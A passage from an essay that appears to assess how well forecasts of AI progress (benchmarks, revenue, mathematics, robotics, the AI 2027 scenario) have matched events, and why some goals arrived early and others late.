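| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
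| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the benchmarks, somewhat low on OSWorld, and 20 points too low on Cybench. Some respondents had thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because they would attract attention from regulators and the press. The forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified were too high. The score had just jumped to 72%, and several respondents argued that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly from that point.

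Respondents erred most on revenue, expecting about half the true figure. This was partly because their starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the real one was about $6.4 billion. They also commonly assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. The error looks smaller when measured in time. At a steady 4.8-fold annual rate, revenue would have passed the forecast $16 billion about seven months into the year, so the error ratio is about 0.6.

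This group did well partly because it expected fast progress in a year when progress was fast, so its accuracy doesn't reflect skill alone. Within the group, though, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast no better than those who expected them later.

The panel behind *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) was more cautious. LEAP regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. In August 2025 Todd joined the panel and forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025, as the AI Digest's respondents had predicted months earlier, and 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, was also well above the panel's average. He expected AI to score 23% by the end of 2026, and it scored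 53% a year before that.

LEAP's forecasters still expected too little progress in the spring of 2026. The research group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecasts for the longest tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, up from a starting figure of 1.5 hours. According to Todd, AI reached three hours that April. By then the superforecasters were no longer the most cautious group. They expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030.

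Todd's list also includes forecasts that were roughly right or may prove too high. He expected the leading companies to reach $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, which may be too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Most of the panel expected people to do 4% of work tasks with AI by the end of 2025, and the share reached 5.7%, so forecasts about everyday use were only a little low.

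He chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own among them, so his list is a less rigorous test than a tournament. But he gives a plausible reason for the direction of the errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Unsure forecasters set their estimates halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so their estimates were all too low. If progress had fallen back to its earlier rate, the same method would have made them all too high.

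### Forecasts about mathematics

Recent forecasts about mathematics all overestimated how long AI would take, and the error was larger for harder goals. Researchers surveyed in 2022 expected the wait for a top-journal theorem to be about four times as long as it was. Those who answered in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize class in about 2054, which overestimated the wait by a factor of about fifteen.

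LEAP's experts came closer, though not by much. Their median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, about 20% by 2030, and 60% by 2040. That would put even odds at about 2037, roughly twelve years after they answered. The proof came after about one year. A quarter of the experts gave at least even odds by 2030, while another quarter gave no more than 10%, so some individuals came much closer than the median.

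Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He says he expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having a new insight. As djbinder recounts, AI first reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, a standard for the world's best high school students, in the middle of 2025, and solved the Riemann hypothesis 16 months later. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted anything like this. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

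The surprise rested on many results. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the Erdős unit distance conjecture, two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis among the problems that people resolved in 2026 with substantial help from AI. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

Informal expectations were similar to those in the surveys. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years earlier, even his most skeptical colleagues would have named AI solving the Millennium problems as a sign that it was time to panic. They chose it because it seemed so remote. This is one person's memory of a common attitude, and it gives no date to score, but it fits the median of 2054.

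In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a goal whose date nobody can predict. They distinguished goals that need steady work, which project managers can estimate fairly well, from goals that need an insight. They argued that forecasts of insights need much wider error bars. They also took the age of the hypothesis as a hint that a proof was probably not close, and the proof took another 14 years. Their other example, still unsolved, was whether P equals NP, a central question about which problems computers can solve quickly. An honest forecast for either in 2012 would have ranged from a few years to more than a century. The survey medians were wrong by a large factor, as any single date from such a wide range was likely to be.

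### A scenario that ran ahead of events

The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and soon surpass people at everything. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February 2026, grades the scenario's predictions for 2025. It calculates a pace of progress for each numerical prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

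Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario. At that rate, everything takes 1/0.65 times as long as predicted, an error ratio of about 1.5. With more data, the estimated pace rose to about 75% in July 2026, which lowers the ratio to 1.3.

The results varied widely by measure. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months later than predicted. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion that even these unusually bullish forecasters had predicted. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the scenario's published graph, which contained an error.

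The scenario was also faster than its authors' median forecast, as Todd notes, because it described the course of events they thought most likely. If AI might take a few years or several decades, the most likely arrival date comes well before the date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving. The ratios of 1.3 to 1.5 therefore exaggerate how far off the authors' beliefs were.

Since then, their forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI agents had improved at coding faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group's dates moved only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

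A bigger change came in the fall, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. In February they had found that AI's contribution to AI research was behind schedule. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. METR's estimate is rough, however. METR would not be surprised by an overall speedup anywhere between 1.3 and 3, and a figure near the bottom of that range could erase the five-month lead.

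## How far do the remembered cases mislead?

Simon was wrong about chess by a factor of 4, and the researchers surveyed in December 2024 were wrong about mathematics by a factor of about 15. Ordinary forecasts tend to miss by less. Levermore (2023), who graded the 2016 survey of AI researchers separately from Alexander, tested the forecasts with every predicted wait multiplied by 1.5, and again with every wait divided by 1.5. Both changes made the forecasts less accurate, so any overall bias in the first six years was probably smaller than a factor of 1.5. People remember the large errors, and how they quote and count errors can also change the direction the errors seem to take.

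### Who gets quoted

At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 computer could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who later chaired ALPAC, replied that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce's caution looks sound 65 years later, but Muehlhauser, who recounts the exchange, had to find it in an old transcript. Because Pierce gave no date, we can't calculate an error ratio for his remark or include it in a list of forecasts.

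Such lists can omit even skeptics who name a date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2029. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, the Singularity Institute's collection recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction and left out Kapor's "no". Similarly, people writing books about the year 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it by then, but may not if they expect it in 2080.

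The press has similar preferences. Grace's 2023 survey gave two dates for nearly the same goal, 2047 and another more than sixty years later. Adamczewski found that the press had reported the earlier date far more widely.

People who need money also have a reason to promise quick results. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that when funding was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Optimists may also be more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that people working specifically on general AI expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. That comparison uses few statements, though, and because general AI hasn't been achieved, we don't know which group is closer to the truth.

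After a success, the forecasts that get remembered are instead the ones that were too pessimistic. Whoever reached the goal has good reason to quote people who thought it was far off, as DeepMind did with "at least a decade" for Go. Nobody has a similar reason to quote a forecast that was nearly right, such as Yamashita's.

Successes also look different when counted alongside the failures that nobody announces. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogs online. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved one of the most famous, the unit distance conjecture. That month, a DeepMind team reported that its best agent had resolved 9 of the 353 open problems it tried, or 2.5%, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In January, another DeepMind-led team had run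 a model on 700 conjectures and solved four.

These low rates are consistent with the surprise being real, because forecasters had mostly been asked when AI would solve the first problem of some kind, and the first is solved long before the typical one. The rates also went out of date quickly, since by Todd's count AI had solved hundreds of important problems by October.

### Counting the goals nobody has reached

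Suppose forecasters predict that each of ten goals will take ten years. Twenty years later, researchers have reached six of them, after 2, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 14 years. Those six took 8 years on average, an error ratio of 0.8, so the goals seem to have come early. But the other four have already taken more than 20 years each. The median for all ten is therefore 12.5 years, halfway between the fifth goal at 11 years and the sixth at 14. That is an error ratio of 1.25, so by this measure the goals came late. The median will stay the same whenever the last four goals arrive, or if they never do, but nobody can calculate the average for all ten yet.

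Someone who checked after ten years would have been misled even more. Only four goals were finished by then, after an average of 5.75 years, and all four were early. But all ten forecasts had come due, so a fair count was already possible, with four goals that had met the date and six that had missed it. This split is only weak evidence of bias, because if each goal had an even chance of meeting its date, six or more of the ten would miss it about 38% of the time.

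Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, tested how much this matters. He simulated 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each one happening by its deadline. When he scored the forecasts before all the deadlines had passed, even this forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. Lehmann then looked at 2,018 settled Metaculus questions. Only 35 of them had deadlines still in the future, and these had settled early because the event had already happened. Including those 35 raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

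His remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline has not passed, even if the event has already happened.

Charles Dillon found the same problem with questions about AI. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* covers 41 questions about when something would happen. Seven had settled, six of them early, and those seven alone suggest that forecasters had expected too little progress. Including the unsettled questions suggests that forecasters had, if anything, been slightly too optimistic. They had given 11 of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of happening by the time he checked. Their probabilities implied that about six or more of those 11 would have happened, but only four had.

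That fits a wider tendency. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, which covers forecasts on many subjects from Metaculus and another site, finds that people overestimated the chance that events would happen, especially when forecasting far ahead.

Under Lehmann's rule, Simon's ten-year predictions stay in the sample because they came due in 1967, but the 2054 forecast for mathematics can't be counted for another 28 years, although AI has already solved two problems of the kind it covers. Ignoring that case until then would be wasteful, and Lehmann would rather have forecasters give a probability for each year, which people can score at any time. Some forecasts about mathematics have also come due, including the superforecasters' view that Olympiad gold by 2025 was very unlikely. So at least part of the pattern of AI reaching mathematics goals earlier than forecast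 remains after the correction.

### Arguments about whether a goal is finished

In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly within three years. They agreed on five descriptions, including a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. An image generator would get ten tries at each, and Alexander would win if it got at least three scenes right in every detail.

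Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). His readers objected, and a team of professional raters accepted only one of the five scenes. They could not find a clear bell on the llama's tail and thought the basketball was more orange than red. In January 2024 they accepted two scenes from a newer program. In June 2025 ChatGPT drew all five correctly, and the judge named in the bet ruled for Alexander, who tells the whole story in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

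If we treat the three years as a forecast, its error ratio is 1/12 by Alexander's first verdict and 1 by the judge's. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* reports that Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had slightly shifted the terms. It also reports that Gary Marcus called Alexander's post about winning a "straw man" that did not fully engage with the arguments against current AI methods.

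Mathematics has clearer standards, but people still disagreed about which problems were unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, because the model had only found solutions that others had already published. On Christmas Day two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved by AI alone. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977. By 4 January, about three months after the false October claim, they had a solution to a different problem, and this time nobody could find an earlier one.

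The 2016 survey led to similar disputes. Levermore judged in early 2023 that AI had met 10 of its 32 milestones, and he estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. But he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15, so the error could be in either direction. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Alexander persuaded him to change two verdicts. One was for StarCraft, where a program had beaten 99.8% of players but not the very best. Alexander also counted the high school essay as met, exactly on time. Levermore later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write a good enough essay, but he still counted the milestone as not yet met because the chatbot came out too late for his February 2023 cutoff.

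Survey respondents estimated when a leading laboratory could do each task within a year if it chose to. Levermore suspects that Angry Birds, the panel's worst miss, remained unsolved mostly because no laboratory seriously tried. If so, the task may have been feasible by the date the panel forecast.

Some people declare success on a narrower version of a goal. DeepMind announced in 2020 that it had solved the 50-year-old problem of protein folding. The structural biologist Stephen Curry (2020) disputed the claim that week on the blog Occam's Typewriter. The organizers of the CASP contest, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), were more careful in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, calling the result a solution to the classical problem "at least for single proteins".

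The opposite happens when people stop counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described how each new success, such as playing good checkers, led critics to say that it was not thinking. In the 1980s companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. By 1986 one was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Yet a 1984 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, said expert systems had no more claim to intelligence than many conventional programs. If people keep excluding goals from AI once they are met, only the unmet goals will count, and the field will always seem to be behind schedule.

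Fixing the wording in advance prevents much of this, but the wording can become outdated. One popular Metaculus question asks when a single "weakly general" system will pass a Turing test, do well on a college entrance exam and play an old video game. In July 2026, two months after AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Metaculus still listed the question as open, with a median date of September 2027.

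### How many independent cases are there?

Most of the results since 2020 that came earlier than forecast did so because large neural networks improved rapidly as developers trained them with more and more computing power. ChatGPT alone met five of the nine milestones that the 2022 panel had placed too late. Forecasters who underestimated this one development would have been wrong about essays, programming, exams and mathematics at once. Go and protein structure prediction depended on an earlier stage of the same development.

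Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If *n* forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about the overall bias as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With 40 milestones and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to about 3. Adding another hundred milestones of the same kind would raise it only from 3.1 to 3.3. The 0.3 is just an illustration, but even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 40 milestones to about 8.

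Dillon also examined 41 questions, each running for less than a year, that asked whether some development would happen by a certain date. The forecasts implied that about 17 or 18 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of a result that low would be only 2.5%, which would be fairly good evidence that the forecasts were too optimistic. Dillon warned that the questions probably were not independent, since faster or slower progress in AI would affect many of them together. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance would be roughly one in five.

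The failures of the 1960s were just as closely related. Simon presented all four of his predictions in one talk. He and the other founders expected handwritten programs to capture the general principles of intelligence, and much of the early work on translation also relied on handwritten rules. When that approach turned out to be inadequate, many forecasts failed together.

Counted this way, the late pattern may consist of only two or three independent cases: handwritten programs, the reliability of self-driving cars, and perhaps the slow growth of computing power. The early pattern may be a single case, neural networks. Self-driving cars also used neural networks, yet they came later than their makers had promised.

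### What a fair sample needs

A fair test would use a list of goals drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed, apply fixed criteria, and count the failures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a list that meets these conditions. Bloom chose 68 important Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and a computer checked the proofs. The best of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the 68, and the others solved none.

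Epoch AI also made extra attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which it left out of the official score. These brought Astra's total to five solved problems, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. A company announcing the same work could have presented five breakthroughs without mentioning the other 63 problems.

That list measures what AI can do, though, not how well people predicted it. Testing for bias also requires forecasts recorded beforehand, preferably by people with nothing to gain from the answer. Survey respondents come fairly close to that, since answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, but they chose to work in AI and may be optimistic about it.

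Superforecasters mostly come from outside the field, but their training may have its own bias. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, points out that predicting no change works well until it fails. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. A common scoring rule penalizes forecasters by the square of the gap between their probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In each year without a catastrophe, someone who correctly says 2% is penalized 0.0004, while someone who says 0% gets no penalty. The accurate forecaster will therefore have the worse record until the catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average. A tournament that lasts a few years could easily rank the wrong forecaster higher.

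The 2016 survey comes closest to a fair sample. Its list of goals was fixed and included some that nobody has reached, and its respondents had little to gain. When Alexander and Levermore graded it in 2023, more than half of its median dates were still in the future. The dates for 28 of the 32 milestones fall before the end of 2026, so a new grading after that could cover nearly the whole list. The other four include the two in mathematics, which AI has already met, decades before the respondents expected.

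## What separates the late goals from the early ones?

The table below compares eleven forecasts. Four come from the 2016 survey, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the exact wordings and median waits. Most of the others are famous errors rather than a fair sample, but the table can still show whether the late goals share something that the early ones lack.

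| Goal | Forecast made | Forecaster | Predicted wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation in important fields | January 1954 | Leon Dostert | 5 | 52 | 10 |
| World chess champion | 1957 | Herbert Simon | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Any work a person can do | 1960 | Herbert Simon | 20 | At least 66 | At least 3.3 |
| Beating the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | Mid-2016 | Survey | 3 | At least 7 | At least 2.3 |
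| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | Mid-2016 | Survey | 5.6 | At least 10.5 | At least 1.9 |
| Driverless rides for the public | September 2012 | Sergey Brin | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Outrunning the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | Mid-2016 | Survey | 11.8 | 9.9 | 0.8 |
| Predicting the overall shapes of proteins | December 2018 | Mohammed AlQuraishi | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Matching the best Putnam competitors | Mid-2016 | Survey | 33.8 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
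| Beating a top Go professional | March 2014 | Rémi Coulom | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Solving a Millennium Prize problem | December 2024 | Survey | 29 | 1.7 | 0.06 |

Some rows depend on the choice of forecaster. For example, Yamashita's forecast would give Go a ratio of 1.2, which is slightly late. Papert's vision project is missing because he set no date for its final goal.

A good explanation of why some goals came late has to identify something that forecasters overlooked or misjudged. The difficulty of the goals isn't enough, because forecasters can allow for it. Everyone who answered the 2016 survey knew that a laundry robot has to handle real cloth, and if they had allowed enough time for that, their forecast would have been accurate however hard the task was.

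### Young fields and interested forecasters

The maturity of a field may affect the size of an error more than its direction. People in a young field haven't yet met most of the obstacles, so they may expect too little work, which fits translation, chess and Simon's forecast about human work. But running robots were also at an early stage in 2016, and the running goal came slightly early. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) recalls that humanoids of that period were notorious for falling on their faces. The Putnam goal also came early, although no program of the time could seriously attempt it. Self-driving cars came late, even though they had covered 300,000 miles when Brin made his promise. The link between maturity and the size of an error has exceptions too, since Coulom was wrong by a factor of 5 about a game that people had been programming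 for decades.

The forecaster's position separates the goals more cleanly. Dostert, Simon and Brin were promoting work that they or their companies were doing, and all four of their forecasts were too optimistic. The other seven forecasts came from people who were not asking anyone to back a deadline, though Coulom and AlQuraishi built systems themselves. Five of those seven goals came early, and only laundry and Angry Birds came late, so this explanation fits nine of the eleven cases. However, three of the four promoters' forecasts date from before 1961, so the cause could be the period rather than the promotion. Hsu, who is not in the table, proposed building a champion Go machine within ten years and was about right.

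### Three goals from one survey

Neither difference applies to the 2016 survey. Its respondents came from the same group of researchers, answered in the same two months, and had nothing to gain from any particular date. They expected machines to master Angry Birds in 3 years, laundry in 5.6 and the Putnam in 33.8, but the Putnam came first.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) tabulates individual answers to one version of the questions, which show how confident people were about the wrong goals. All 15 people who answered about Angry Birds thought machines had at least an even chance of winning within ten years. Estimates for the Putnam ranged from 5 to 1,000 years, and about three-quarters of the 18 respondents said more than 11. DeepSeek achieved a near-perfect score in November 2025, after nine and a half years.

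The survey's laundry goal, which covered only folding, is still unmet. After the robot games in Beijing in August 2026, the New Zealand news site interest.co.nz reported that folding was still a challenge for robots and that none could reliably do a whole wash, from carrying the basket to ironing.

The case of Angry Birds, in which players launch birds from a slingshot to knock down structures that shelter green pigs, is less clear. A human beat a program at a contest in Sydney fifteen years after Deep Blue's victory, according to The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds, man triumphs over machine*. The organizer, Jochen Renz, said that chess is clearly defined, whereas in Angry Birds nobody knows what will happen. *Heuristic Search For Physics-Based Problems* (2023) points out that some levels can be won only by setting off a precise chain reaction, so a program has to foresee much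 more than where the bird will land. People were still winning in 2023, when Alexander graded the survey. Researchers were still using the game in August 2025 to test how well AI models reason about physical objects (*DeepPHY*, 2025), but that doesn't settle whether the best players would still win, so the table counts only the seven years to 2023.

### Moravec's paradox

The survey's mistake is known as Moravec's paradox, which Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* traces to a 1988 book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He and others had noticed that computers did well on intelligence tests but could not see and move as well as a small child. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* quotes a later version, "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard."

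Michie had thought such skills feel simple because people practise them all their lives without noticing, but Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so people inherit these skills in a highly developed form. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and with effort.

This explains the forecasters' error as well as the delay. A researcher who has never thought about laundry robots may ask how hard folding is for a person. Most people can learn to fold a shirt in an afternoon, but in some years half of the students who enter the Putnam score no more than 1 point out of 120. Anyone who judged by human effort would rank the three goals in the same order as the survey. The paradox had been well known for decades by 2016, so knowing about it was evidently not enough to correct for it.

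Cloth is hard for robots to handle because its shape changes with every movement, and engineers usually design grippers for objects of a fixed size. People can also feel texture and dampness through their skin, as the computer scientist Danica Kragic notes in Knowable Magazine's *Why robots can't fold laundry*.

A rival explanation is that robotics has had fewer researchers and less money than other AI research, partly because investors expect low returns. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* gives this as part of the reason for the gap. Billions of dollars have since gone into humanoid robot companies, so if money was the main obstacle, the gap should soon narrow.

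### Robots in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, 21 humanoid robots entered a half-marathon in Beijing alongside human runners, and only six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). All six took more than two and a half hours, with operators guiding them throughout. On 19 April 2026, a robot called Flash finished the same event in 50 minutes 26 seconds while steering itself (闫, 2026, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*). The human record is 57 minutes 20 seconds. At Flash's average pace, 5 km takes just under 12 minutes, which is faster than any person has run that distance, so the table counts the survey's running goal as met. In August, a humanoid ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58 (ABC News, 2026, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*).

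Stairs and doors were still a problem in March 2026, when Quanta Magazine asked two leading roboticists whether their best-known humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics said, "Not reliably." Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was totally solved either.

Sorting the eleven goals into software and physical tasks works only moderately well. It fits seven of them, if Simon's "any work" counts as physical. The exceptions were chess, translation and Angry Birds, which were software goals that came late, and running, which was a physical goal that came early.

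Predictability seems to matter more. A runner follows a known route on a track that doesn't change shape, whereas a laundry robot has to recover when a sleeve slips out of its grip. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, made a similar point in Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025), saying that robots handle complex tasks well in controlled surroundings. On this view, Angry Birds is like laundry, because it is hard to predict how a tower will collapse, even in software. But this distinction comes from looking at the results, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

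### Rodney Brooks's predictions

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept the best long record of a skeptic's predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

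Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that they had held up pretty well, but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. In the middle of 2026 he settled seven more before their dates had arrived, six in his favor and one, about space tourism, against him. That left 19 open, according to Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. These are his main predictions about robots and driverless taxis:

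| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in mid-2026, by his account |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory robot carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 | No plausible demonstration |
| A laboratory robot gets around almost any American home | 2026 | No demonstration |
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one |
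| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | 2028 | Waymo expected to reach ten cities in 2026 |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 | Very slow progress |
| A driverless taxi picks up and drops off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo appears to do this, with human help |

His record is strong, but the form of his predictions makes it look stronger than it is. "No earlier than 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2029 or 2090, so such a prediction can fail only if progress is faster than he expected, and it gives no error ratio. He made few predictions that something would happen by a given date, and some of those were wrong. For example, he expected a conversational program with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and judged in January 2026 that this had been too optimistic.

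Brooks also grades his own forecasts. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, six and a half years after he forecast that such a service was at least fourteen years away. He doesn't count this as an error, because remote staff can advise the cars and paid helpers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. But he accepts the same kind of service when he grades the fifty-city prediction. By that looser standard, his forecast of 2032 or later was wrong, with an error ratio below 1/2.

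None of his predictions concerned mathematics, exams or programming. He did expect a new "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, and large language models fit that description, but he says he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date. His record therefore supports skepticism about robots in homes and on streets, but we can't tell from it whether he would have done better than the surveys on the goals that came early.

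### Cheap tests and general methods

All five early goals were measurable, meaning that an agreed test could score success with little effort. This was true of Go and protein structure prediction, of running, which needs only a stopwatch, and of the Putnam, whose problems have known solutions. Even an original proof can be easy to test. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines. Nobody could check that by hand, but independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checking programs had accepted it.

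Translation, driving, laundry and "any work" had no such test when people made the forecasts. Only chess and Angry Birds came late despite having one, so this explanation also fits nine of the eleven cases. It also suggests that forecasters may have gone wrong by judging difficulty by human effort. A machine, unlike a person, can attempt a measurable task millions of times and learn from the score. Robots learning to run have the same advantage if they can practice in simulators, where falls do no damage. Béchard reports in *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* that most humanoids still learn either in simulators or under remote control.

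A test helps little without a method that can learn from it and enough computing power to run that method. In 1957 chess had a perfect test but lacked both the method and the computing power. The last explanation is that goals come early when a general method, backed by growing computing power, can be applied to them. This is how neural networks succeeded at Go, proteins and mathematics, and probably running. The explanation fits ten of the eleven cases. The exception is driving, which came late even though the cars used neural networks.

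That is the best score of the five, but the explanation is hard to use in advance. By 2016 a neural network had already beaten professional game testers on 47% of a set of old Atari games, as respondents read in the survey. Anyone asking which goal the method would reach next might well have chosen Angry Birds. Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the Riemann hypothesis. In late 2025, 21 people on Metaculus expected a solution around December 2059, but it came about a year after their forecast, an error ratio of about 1/34.

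Researchers also disagree about how much computing power has contributed to AI progress. The 2023 survey asked how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of each input. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. They thought all the inputs mattered substantially, but individual answers varied widely.

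### Which explanation would predict a new case?

Eleven cases are too few to test five explanations. If someone labeled each goal "early" or "late" by tossing a coin, the labels would match at least nine of the eleven results about 3% of the time. With five independent sets of coin tosses, the chance that at least one set would match that well is about 15%. With twenty it is almost 50%, and people have surely considered at least twenty possible explanations of AI's successes and failures. A chance match is actually more likely than these figures suggest, because anyone labeling the goals now knows which ones came late, and several of the early goals depended on the same advance in neural networks.

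An explanation is useful for forecasting only if people can apply it before they know the result. Two of the five meet that condition fairly well: whether there is a test that is easy to run, and whether the forecaster is promoting the work. Moravec's paradox also gives a practical reason not to judge how hard a task will be for AI by how hard it is for a person.

These explanations lead to the same conclusion about some new forecasts. According to Brooks, the head of one humanoid robot company has said that such robots will be in 10% of American homes by 2030. This is a promoter's forecast about a physical task with no easy test, so each explanation implies that it is probably too optimistic.

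Two forecasts from the 2023 survey could help separate the explanations. Respondents estimated that AI would take 17 years to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home, and a different group estimated 19 years for it to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. Neither group was promoting a product, and neither goal has an easy, agreed test. If goals run late because they lack such a test, both should be late. If they run late because they involve the physical world rather than just software, the wiring should be late and the paper early. AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, so the paper will probably come well before 2042, which would be evidence against measurability as the only explanation.

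## How have predictions about AI safety problems themselves turned out?

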